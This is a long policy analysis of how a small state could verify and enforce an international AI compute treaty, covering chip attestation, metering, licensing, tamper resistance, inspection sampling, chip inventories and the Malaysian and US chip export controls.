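If a tenth of the segments are false, 29 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a false one, however long the run was. Suppose the cloud company declared a run that used all 1,200 chips for the weekend and divided it into 1,000 segments. Repeating 29 of them would take 16 H100s just over four days, which is most of the five days the draft gives a state to explain itself.

The comparison in the last step can only be approximate, because parallel chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. A cheat might therefore be able to construct snapshots that pass without doing the declared training. Ansari notes that existing schemes are not provably secure and that no production system works at the scale of frontier training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) specifies a stricter record. Each entry commits the developer to the state of the model before and after an update,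 and neighbouring entries must match up to form a chain. The verifier checks the signatures on the chain, replays selected updates and rejects the run if either check fails.

Someone also has to provide a place for the re-runs, since a developer will not give its code to a rival government. Harack and colleagues intend their mutually verified data centre for this purpose. The parties would build and guard it together, and it would release only the results of the checks. A small state could use such a centre without operating it, which makes re-running unusually easy to delegate. The state would still have to obtain the code, data and snapshots from the developer.

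Re-running a declared job can confirm it but cannot rule out an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating the total work from power sensors and subtracting the declared jobs. According to the paper, this is suitable where a small undeclared remainder is acceptable, and the paper deals with operations that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's limits are much tighter. If the sensors left 5% of the cloud company's computing unexplained, the remainder would equal the output of 60 chips, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in under two days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

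Network records offer another check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world. It hashes everything that passes in or out and removes places in the traffic where an operator could hide a message. The verifier keeps only the hashes. Later it can pick some and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work to test whether it would have produced that traffic. The device wouldn't prevent a secret training run, but it would make it hard to send the resulting model out over the network. It works only if somebody monitors the building for other ways to get data out. Cankaya and colleagues leave that monitoring to others, along with re-running the work and judging compliance.

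### Chips that enforce a rule themselves

A chip could prevent a violation instead of reporting it. Under offline licensing, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then needs permission to continue. It generates a random number, which the operator passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a message containing the number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, adds the allowance and starts counting down again. The random number ensures that each licence works only once and on only one chip. The operator can carry the messages by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal speed, so the authority can nearly disable a chip by withholding a licence.

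How often the chips need new licences depends on the compute threshold they enforce. Each licence would have to expire after less than ten days of work to ensure that the cloud company's 1,200 chips could never together reach 10²⁴ FLOP without a renewal. For a threshold of 10²² FLOP, it would have to expire after a little over two hours. A computer could issue licences that fast, but somebody would have to give it a rule for deciding which requests to grant.

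*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a milder version in which the state being checked grants its own licences. A small, known group of its chips would sign them, and the verifier would monitor all communication with that group. The verifier would see every licence but could not refuse one.

Aarne and Petrie examined a more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and its secure processor, and erases the keys if someone breaks in. All instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can count operations across a whole job, record which data went in and block work that breaks a rule. The parties can change the rule later. Unlike a simple meter, the processor could also show which chips worked together, because it handles the traffic between them.

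The designers said they were confident that some variant is feasible, but according to Ansari they warned that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Nobody has published an estimate of how much sending everything through another processor would slow a chip down.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari divides his 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He calls a mechanism near-term if the remaining work is engineering, and says it requires research if it is plausible but has no working prototype. Software location checks, chip registries and attestation with existing commercial features are near-term. Metering, re-running training, FlexHEG, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences require research. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and he took the more cautious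 view where sources disagreed.

He picks six mechanisms as the core of a multilateral treaty. Four of them (metering, re-running, FlexHEG and off-switches) still require research. Governments could start using the other two now, physical inspection and control over chip factories and their equipment, but the example state has no staff for inspections and no chip factories.

The two large studies from 2025 find equipment outside the chip more promising. Harack and colleagues think that new on-chip features would take several years to design and deploy widely, whereas external devices might take only several months of concentrated work. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, are easier for the parties to inspect, and can be attached to chips already in use. This matters to the example state because, if the security features on its 2,000 H100s proved inadequate, replacing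 the chips would cost $60 million at the price of $30,000 each used in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the same advantages but gives no date, and the unsolved problems it lists suggest that several months is optimistic for anything beyond a first device. To see all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign networking hardware that is proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Precise accounting might need a sensor for every chip, or millions worldwide. Harack and colleagues themselves say that the cost and time of installing the network equipment at scale are unknown. They consider data-centre rules unverifiable today, and their hopes for such rules assume five years of serious effort.

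Cankaya and colleagues have since filled in some of the missing detail for network equipment. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, which fits the shorter estimate, but they have not built one yet.

### Who would explain last weekend

If all these mechanisms worked, each could save the example state some effort, but each would also leave a decision to somebody.

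| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | State work it could save | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing features; research needed for treaty use | Visits to check the servers' software | Which versions to approve |
| Metering | Research needed | Estimating usage from company logs | Which chips worked together |
| Workload classification | Usable with cooperative operators; near-term against evaders | Constant observation of data halls | Whether the training was permitted |
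| Re-running | Research needed | Reconstructing a declared job from logs | Whether a mismatch is an error or a lie |
| Offline licensing | Research needed | Visits to stop unauthorised work | Who gets a licence |
| FlexHEG | Research needed | Checking each job before it starts | What the rule is and when to change it |

Now suppose another member complains that the cloud company trained a model last weekend without approval. Attestation shows approved firmware on all 1,200 chips. The classifier flagged 300 of them as training for the full 48 hours, and their meters add up to 5 × 10²² FLOP. If one customer used all 300 for a single run, that run was five times the threshold and needed approval. But no approval was needed if six customers used 50 chips each for separate runs, because each run stayed below 10²² FLOP.

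The state could learn which account used which chips from the company's scheduling records, if it got them in time. If there were six accounts, someone would also have to find out whether they belonged to six unrelated customers or to one customer using six names. That takes company registers, payment records and perhaps a few interviews, and the chip can't help with it. Foreign engineers could do most of the technical analysis.

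Koopmanschap and Barten start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and treat offline licensing as a way to reduce the inspectors' involvement later. The state would therefore still have to host the coalition's inspectors at first.

If the evidence remains ambiguous, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or have the cluster paused. It also suggests that a host government's failure to report a violation could count as a sign of complicity, since the government should normally notice the violation before an international body does. That assumption is reasonable for a government with inspectors, but in the example state the coalition might receive the alarms and meter readings first, and the government might learn of the violation from the complaint.

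## Tamper resistance: whether the chip's report can be trusted

The alarms and meter readings from the disputed weekend would not be reliable evidence if someone had tampered with the chips that produced them. A person who copied a chip's private key could sign invented reports. A person who altered the hardware that measures the work would not need the key, because the chip itself would sign the wrong numbers. Under a treaty, the suspected party may own the building that houses the chips, so it would not have to break in to reach them.

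### Resistance, evidence and response

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call a device tamper-resistant if attacking it costs more than some attackers, though not necessarily all, can afford. Setting a chip in a material that is hard to remove can achieve this. Tamper evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone lifts a server's lid, lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply afterwards but doesn't prevent it. A device with tamper response reacts when it detects an intrusion. Some commercial security modules, for instance, erase their keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, and they concede that a perfect guarantee may be hard to obtain.

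A seal is the cheapest of these protections, but it only works if someone inspects it. Tamper response works without an inspector, but its sensors need power even when the chip is switched off or unplugged, so the device usually needs a battery. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to do without the battery, in which the chip derives its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall. Drilling through the wall changes those properties, so the chip can no longer recreate the key.

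Someone also has to find out that the device has reacted to tampering. *Technical Options* suggests that each chip could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone would investigate if the signal stopped. A tamper response would still lead to a visit.

False alarms are another problem, especially if the response permanently disables the chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the example state would lose two chips annually, worth about $60,000.

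### What vendors say about physical access

Security research published in 2025 and 2026 has shown that a valid attestation is not reliable evidence once a skilled attacker has had physical possession of the hardware. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes some of this work.

The vendors say their products are not designed to stop such attacks. In *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a technical guide to the H100's generation and the next one, NVIDIA says that confidential computing should withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but it lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The protected mode also relies on a central processor from AMD or Intel. AMD responded to one of the new findings in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical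 attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigation. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released updates for a different attack that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack outside its threat model. A treaty body could require operators to install such updates and use attestation to check which version is installed, but it could not count on the vendor to write them.

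The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents chips from a cloud company mainly worries about other tenants and about software that could read its data. It relies on the cloud company to guard the building. A treaty body cannot rely on the cloud company for this, because the company is one of the parties it has to check.

Confidential computing can also interfere with usage reports. In the full protected mode, NVIDIA turns off the chip's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is running. A regulator who wanted to measure usage with those counters would have to use a developer mode that leaves them on, and accept the risk of exposing the customer's workload.

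Newer chips extend the protected mode to larger groups. The guide describes a mode in which eight H100s work together, which goes beyond what Ansari reported. The data passing between those chips is unencrypted, but Blackwell chips encrypt it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection across a whole rack of the later Vera Rubin chips. Wider coverage helps with attesting large jobs, but it does not in itself make any chip harder to open.

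### Sealed enclosures and cameras

The most ambitious remedy is a sealed enclosure like the one in FlexHEG. Such enclosures already exist for much smaller security processors. According to *Technical Options*, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard, in mid-2025. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model had been broken. It was unclear how well they would resist a state-backed attacker.

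AI chips are harder to enclose, mainly because of heat. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving a hole that an attacker could use. One proposal is to send the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues say that nobody has yet extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on these chips. Ansari cites an estimate by the FlexHEG designers that reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

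Repairs complicate the choice of enclosure size. *Technical Options* predicts that large enclosures will be faster to design and deploy than small ones, because they need less adaptation to each chip. But for security, nobody should be able to reopen an enclosure after closing it. If 5% of chips failed each year, about a third of sealed eight-chip servers would contain a dead chip after a year, as would nearly every sealed 72-chip rack. The builder could include spare chips, at extra cost, or the treaty body could send someone to watch each repair and reseal the enclosure.

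Seals and cameras are closer to being ready for use. *Technical Options* says that methods from nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres usually have cameras already. Some older seals can apparently be defeated, but defeating those on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed would probably be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The example state could use both seals and cameras with its existing H100s. Foreign staff could watch the pictures from abroad, but someone on site would still have to clean the lenses and find out why a camera had stopped sending pictures.

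A treaty body could also reduce the number of things it has to protect. The network device specified by Cankaya and colleagues sits at the edge of a data centre, so the example state would need perhaps three of them instead of 2,000 sealed chips. Three devices are easier to guard, but inspectors would still have to make sure that no cable bypassed them. The devices can use reprogrammable circuits, which are harder to sabotage in advance because an attacker in the supply chain cannot know what design the circuits will later hold. Cankaya and colleagues expect physical security and adversarial testing to become the main technical challenge at full scale.

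### Who might tamper in the example state

Most research on verification assumes a much more capable adversary than the example state's government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers attacks by the best-resourced states and leaves weaker adversaries to future work. Ansari, however, distinguishes between companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states with specialised chip laboratories. He argues that tamper protection need not be perfect, but that it should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips.

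The example state's government is unlikely to attack the chips themselves, because it has no chip laboratory and has easier ways to break the agreement. It could leave a data hall off the register, delay an inspector's visa or fail to answer a complaint, and tamper resistance would not prevent any of these. If the government did contribute to an attack, it would probably be mainly by ignoring one, perhaps because the cloud company's owner has friends in the ministry.

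The cloud company has more opportunity and a clearer motive. Approval for a large training run takes time, and a customer might pay extra to avoid it. The company's engineers control the servers every day, but that work doesn't teach them how to take a chip apart. They would probably try software first, such as loading altered firmware or disguising one kind of job as another. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with attacks on firmware, provided the chip makers enforce secure boot properly.

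A smuggler who wants chips to work elsewhere can simply unplug them if nobody investigates chips that stop reporting. Forging their location reports becomes worthwhile only when silence prompts an investigation or disables the chip. Even then, he has to spend less on each chip than he can sell it for. This limit is loose, because a chip that costs $30,000 legally might sell for much more where nobody can buy one legally. *Technical Options* says the per-device cost of defeating the best enclosures is difficult to estimate.

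A foreign power would bring its own specialists and money. It might choose the example state because nobody there is monitoring the chips, and it could work through the cloud company by renting from it or secretly buying it. If the agreement closely monitored chips in powerful countries, unmonitored chips elsewhere would become more valuable. A foreign power could also use the state to pass chips on to a third country. O'Gara and colleagues mention smuggling through third countries as a reason the United States might extend its export controls to those countries.

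The cloud company therefore seems most likely to tamper with chips, followed closely by smugglers once someone starts investigating chips that don't report. This is a judgement based on motives and means, since there is no treaty yet and so no record of violations. A foreign power is probably less likely to try, but it could do more damage and would be much harder to stop.

### Whether weaker protection is enough

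*Technical Options* suggests that protection a sophisticated attacker could defeat may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a major effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. This argument applies only partly to the example state. Few people there could mount such an attack, but the state has no large security service and might not notice an attempt. The coalition's intelligence agencies would have to help watch for one.

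Signed firmware and seals are probably enough protection against the cloud company's own engineers if someone checks the seals. They should also stop many smugglers, who can usually find an easier target. This protection only has to make an attack unprofitable or easy to notice.

The weaker protection is not enough against a foreign power unless someone also inspects the hardware. Ansari finds some reassurance in the idea that physically altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive, even for a capable state. But the draft treaty's limits are so low that an attacker would not need thousands. Sixty H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, and a good laboratory might well manage to alter that many.

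Whether the chip's report can be trusted may also change over time. O'Gara and colleagues note that the equipment for some hardware attacks is becoming cheaper. They hope that frequent upgrades will help, since a new generation of chips can fix known weaknesses and force attackers to start again. They put the life of an AI chip at around three years. But a state with little money may keep its H100s for much longer, which would give attackers more time to find an attack that works on all of them.

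### How many chips an inspector must check

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose someone has altered 20 of the example state's 2,000 chips, and an inspector picks 280 at random from the register. Each altered chip has a 14% chance of being picked and an 86% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all 20 is about 0.86²⁰, or 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of picking at least one.

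In general, with N chips in total, K of them altered and n checked, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

The exact figure is slightly higher, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

Sampling is best at catching large violations, which matter most, at least for training runs. If someone has altered only two chips, a sample of 280 will probably miss both. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one, the inspector would have to check about 1,550 chips, more than three-quarters of the total. But two H100s would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The foreign power's six-month run uses 60 chips, and a sample of just under 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

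The inspector must choose individual chips at random rather than open 35 whole servers and check all eight chips in each. If the 20 altered chips were all in three of the 250 servers, opening 35 servers would include at least one of those three only 37% of the time. Choosing individual chips takes more work, because a random sample of 280 would be spread over about 175 servers, five times as many to open.

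These calculations all assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample. If each altered chip had only a 50% chance of being recognised, the inspector would need to check about 555 chips instead of 280 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20. If only two chips were altered, checking all 2,000 at that recognition rate would give a 75% chance of catching at least one. An inspector who could not recognise the alteration would find no altered chips, however large the sample.

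Tampering is easiest to detect when a chip is missing. If someone copied a chip's key into a decoy and sold the chip, the inspector would only have to look in the server. A broken seal is also easy to see. But copying a key might leave no visible mark, and finding a change inside the chip could require laboratory tests. The hardest case to detect is a backdoor inserted into a whole production run before delivery, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. Comparing the chips with one another would reveal no difference, because they would all have the same flaw.

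### Whether visiting inspectors could do the work

Inspectors could do most of this work instead of the state's own staff. Under the draft treaty, resident inspectors would already be at declared sites, and a visiting team could probably do the sampling. If opening and examining a server took an hour, two inspectors working separately could check 175 servers in about 11 working days. Two such visits a year would take far less labour than keeping six inspectors in the country, although the owners could not use each server while it was open.

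Seals could shorten the visits. An inspector could walk past all 250 servers in a day or two, compare each seal with a photograph from the last visit, and open the servers whose seals looked wrong, plus a smaller random sample. With a little training, a local official could check the seals between visits. This would be a cheap way for the state to contribute, but bribing the official might cost the cloud company less than attacking a chip.

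Visits would have to be unpredictable. If the operator knew the date, it could finish a prohibited run beforehand and replace the altered chips. Even a surprise visit might come too late to stop a run that took less than ten days, though inspectors could still find the broken seal or altered chip left behind. The risk of discovery might deter a company that wants to stay in business, but a foreign power might already have the result it wanted by the time it was caught.

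Detailed examination is harder on a visit. The inspectors would probably need the manufacturer's help to know what an untouched chip looks like, and might have to send suspicious chips to a laboratory abroad. Cutting a chip open destroys it, so cutting open all 280 would cost about $8.4 million in hardware. The inspectors could instead use seals and non-destructive tests for most of the sample and cut open only a few chips. Ansari mentions a proposed scheme for auditing AI developers in which the highest level of assurance includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of hardware samples. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

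However the inspectors examine the sample, they can draw it only from the register, so an unlisted chip has no chance of selection.

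## What the state must still do: first inventory, customs and enforcement

Inspections and location checks both start from a register of chips, and some chips will not be on it. The vendor can help register chips that respond to location checks. Old models, smuggled chips, chips in storage and chips from makers outside the scheme will probably never respond, so a state that joins an agreement would have to find them some other way.

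### Chips that never report

An old chip may have no suitable key. Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the H100's generation, so the previous model, the A100, lacks it. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 50 A100s. Seven second-hand servers with eight A100s each would exceed it. As richer buyers replace their A100s, many of those servers may end up in countries that cannot afford new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude legacy chips without built-in security from their analysis. They think devices outside the chip might verify such hardware, but say it is an open question whether this would work in every case.

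A smuggled chip may have a working key, but its new owner has strong reason not to install the reporting software. Even if the vendor enrolled the key at the factory, the verifier wouldn't know which government should look for the chip.

Nvidia's software covers only Nvidia's chips, but a data centre might also use chips from AMD or the Chinese company Huawei, which would need their own schemes. Each maker would have to build a key into its chips, write the software and give the verifier a list of public keys. A maker whose government has stayed out of the agreement has little reason to do this. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at a factory that nobody can track, but a coalition can do this only if the factory's government agrees or gives in to pressure.

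Chips in storage don't respond to verification requests, use electricity or produce network traffic. Eight boxed servers hold 64 chips, four times the draft treaty's limit, and a few technicians could have them running within days. Once the state has found the crates, a numbered seal on each one and occasional visits would be enough to monitor them.

### The search on the first day

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems. The coalition has to stop anyone from misusing the chips it already monitors, bring every newly made chip into a monitored facility, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

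They expect the work on monitored chips and new chips to remain feasible even if the agreement's limits become much stricter. Inspectors watch known chips one by one, and only a handful of factories make new ones. If monitoring fails, the coalition can cut the power to a facility or stop production. It has no such fallback for hidden chips, because it can't cut the power to a facility it doesn't know about.

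If the tracking of new chips works, they argue, the coalition needs to search for hidden chips only when a state enters the agreement, because no new chips could reach an unmonitored building after that. This helps a state with few officials, because the search eventually ends and borrowed staff can do a temporary job more easily than a permanent one. But the hardest task comes first, when the law is new, the staff are inexperienced and there is no earlier register to check against.

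Their figures indicate how hard the search is. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owner, but the facilities it identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

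The 10 MW figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence for a lower limit and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a deliberately hidden facility could escape detection even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

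The example state's sites are all much smaller. At about one kilowatt per chip, the cloud facility draws 1.2 MW, the telecoms company's servers 0.6 MW and the university's 0.2 MW. The 24 chips that someone drove to a warehouse would draw about 24 kilowatts, far less than an ordinary supermarket.

Electricity records are more promising, at least in a small country. AI servers tend to use a lot of power at a steady rate. So do cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories, so Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power data can pick out small facilities worldwide. But the example state only has to check customers within its borders. The electricity company could list everyone who draws more than 100 kilowatts around the clock, and officials could visit the names they didn't recognise. This would probably find a hall with a few hundred chips, but it could miss 24 chips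 in a cold store or extra servers in one of the telecoms company's exchanges.

The government is better placed than any foreign body to carry out the first inventory, because it can get the electricity company's cooperation and holds the building permits, tax files and customs forms. But foreign bodies have the satellites and the vendors' sales records, so the inventory would need their help too.

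Comparing two lists can also show roughly how many chips are missing from both. Suppose the vendors' records list 1,900 chips in the example state, the owners declare 1,800, and 1,710 serial numbers appear on both lists. The owners have then declared 90% of the chips that the vendors know about. If they were equally likely to declare a chip that the vendors don't know about, the total would be

1,900 × 1,800 / 1,710 = 2,000

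The two lists together contain 1,990 different chips, so about ten would be missing from both. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate is reasonable when chips are left off by carelessness, but a smuggler keeps chips off both lists on purpose, so adding 24 smuggled chips to the warehouse would not change any number in the formula.

The claim that one search is enough also assumes that no chip enters unnoticed afterwards and that the limit stays the same. A state with poor customs control would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves expect better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, which would force an agreement to lower its limits over time. If the draft's limit fell from 16 H100s to eight, the state would have to look for clusters that had been exempt, and these would be even harder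 to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically feasible. They say that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may obstruct enforcement before technical limits do. A joining state might know which warehouse to search but have no legal power to search it. The paper also doesn't examine how members would check one another's domestic enforcement.

### Malaysia's missing list of importers

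Malaysia has tried to do part of this work without a treaty. It has many more data centres than the example state, as well as a customs service and a 2010 export-control law. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The permit did not apply to chips arriving for use in Malaysia, so the ministry would learn about an importer only if that company later applied to send the chips elsewhere.

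By then police were already investigating an alleged diversion of Nvidia chips, and had been since April 2025, according to a report linked in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). The investigation concerns several entities in Malaysia with links to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Investigators suspect these entities of diverting chips to China, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, but this remains unproven.

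The United States tightened its own controls in November 2026 with a BIS rule that was released in the middle of the month and took effect on 19 November. Accounts differ on which countries now need a licence for advanced chips. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, counts four countries in South-east Asia. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds the United Arab Emirates.

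The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US Commerce Secretary can designate more. Bloomberg's count is correct for its region but leaves out Brazil. The rule probably covers the Emirates separately. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also restores an older licence requirement for three existing groups of countries, and the Emirates belong to one of them.

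Exporters to the five added countries need no licence if they file certain reports and the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. Otherwise, BIS decides case by case. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* adds that BIS will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US licensing system. So a state's ability to police chips already affects whether its companies can buy them, even though no AI treaty exists.

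On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he was still seeking official information from Washington about the AI chip restrictions. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once he received it. The next day his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a separate review under Malaysian law. According to Alhadjri and Zain, local authorities would check whether chips that entered or passed through the country had gone on elsewhere, and whether the shipments were legal.

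On 1 December, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of the companies. The Straits Times reports that the ministry and customs wanted to create records in a public registry and monitor whether the equipment later left the country.

The government has a list of 117 approved projects but does not know who imports their chips. A project approval identifies a building and its developer, but the servers inside may belong to a tenant, and the importer named on the customs form may be a distributor or a freight company. The form also carries a tariff code, but the international codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so an official could read every import declaration without learning which shipments contained Nvidia's best chips.

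Johari could have asked the operators, and apparently intended to. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that he said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. However, an operator that has diverted chips is unlikely to declare them. With an American list, customs could check the declarations against an independent record, and any company that appeared in only one of the two would be worth inspecting.

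Washington may not have a complete list either. Before November, shipments of these chips to Malaysia did not generally need a US licence, so BIS had no licence applications for them. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build servers, and those companies may know the final customer better than Nvidia does. BIS would have to collect the older records from several firms. Recipients of new shipments should be easier to identify, because licence applications and the reports on US-owned data centres will name them.

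The minister also had reasons to emphasise what he didn't know. The controls serve American policy, and Malaysia wants investment in its data centres. His prime minister objected to other US conditions on the same day. So part of the problem may be that Malaysia had not tried very hard to find out. Even so, Malaysia is a fairly capable state, with more capacity than the example state would start with, and nearly 17 months after the permit rule it still had no usable record of its AI chip importers.

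### What location software would have told the minister

If every Nvidia chip in Malaysia had been running location software in November, Nvidia could have challenged them all from a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, because it knows the public keys of the chips it makes. Chips that replied within a few milliseconds would have been in or around the capital. If Nvidia had shared the results, Johari would have had a first count of those chips without any import records. He could have repeated the check each month to see whether the number was falling.

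This helps a state compile its first inventory as well as check a finished register. It would be less useful near a border. Johor has many of Malaysia's data centres, and timed replies cannot reliably distinguish a chip there from one across the strait in Singapore. That might not matter to an American official, since the United States now requires licences for both countries, but it would matter to a Malaysian registrar, because Malaysia can search only its own side of the strait.

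The count would not have included importers' names. A reply proves which key signed it, but the key does not identify who bought the chip, who cleared it through customs or who owns it now. If the software requires an account, Nvidia's customer records might include the name of the company that installed it, but that company might be a contractor running servers for someone else.

If someone did send chips from Malaysia to China, the software would have shown only that they had stopped responding from nearby, as it would for chips switched off in Johor. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the chips' last known owner and address, which the missing registry should contain. Nvidia plans to require location checks from some foreign cloud companies, but this would not fill the gap for chips held by anyone else.

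### Chips that stay put while foreigners use them

A foreign company can use a chip without importing it, by renting it remotely. Before the November rule, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in data centres outside China, including in South-east Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The chip stays where it is while the tenant sends in code and data over the internet and gets the results back, so a location check would succeed every time.

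In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round its existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computation to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

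The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch put this at about 750 H100s. In the example state, the cloud company would exceed the threshold if it rented 800 of its 1,200 chips to a Chinese customer. The telecoms company could rent out all 600 of its chips and stay below it. But chips in linked data centres that share work count together, so the telecoms company and the university would exceed the threshold if they ran their 800 chips as one system for a Chinese customer.

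A data centre can also become subject to the rule long after it has bought its chips, because its owner or operator must get permission if it later starts providing the restricted service, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provided such a service have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and an exporter must treat missing information as a warning sign.

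Customer checks are difficult because the tenant may be a local company with a foreign parent, or an intermediary that trains a model for someone else. The rule covers both, so someone has to trace the ownership through company registers, sometimes in several countries, as with the accounts behind a disputed training run.

Usage attestation would help with some of the rest. Signed meters could show whether an account had used more than 750 chips at once, provided that the cloud company's records correctly linked each chip to its customer. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, unless they can also generate new content. A classifier that recognises training from power and memory readings would not show whether a model is exempt, so someone would have to examine the model or the customer's business.

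An AI treaty would face the same problem, and most proposals do little to address it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and only the MIRI draft restricts access to cloud services for people in non-member states.

Almost every country already requires banks to identify the real owners of company accounts, so that officials can detect money laundering. The example state might be able to extend this requirement to its one cloud company and have the same office enforce it. The office's officials would already know how to trace a shell company, but they would still need technical advice about what counts as a large training run.

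### Work that needs a government

Foreign experts could do much of the remaining work. The difficulty is that some of it requires powers that only the host government has.

The state needs legal authority before it can carry out the inventory. A coalition lawyer could write a model law in a few weeks, and small states could adopt it with minor changes, but only the national legislature can make it binding on the cloud company. Before the first inventory begins, the law would have to require owners to declare their chips, or they could refuse. A state that ratified first and legislated later might use up most of the draft's 120 days waiting for parliament.

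Customs officers have to notice a server when it arrives and record who will use it. This may require less expertise than it seems, because officers could start by inspecting any crate of computer equipment worth about as much per kilogram as an AI server. Eight H100s cost about $240,000 and the server that holds them weighs roughly 130 kg, so it is worth more than $1,800 a kilogram. Smugglers would respond by understating the price on the invoice, so customs would also need X-ray images, tip-offs and random checks.

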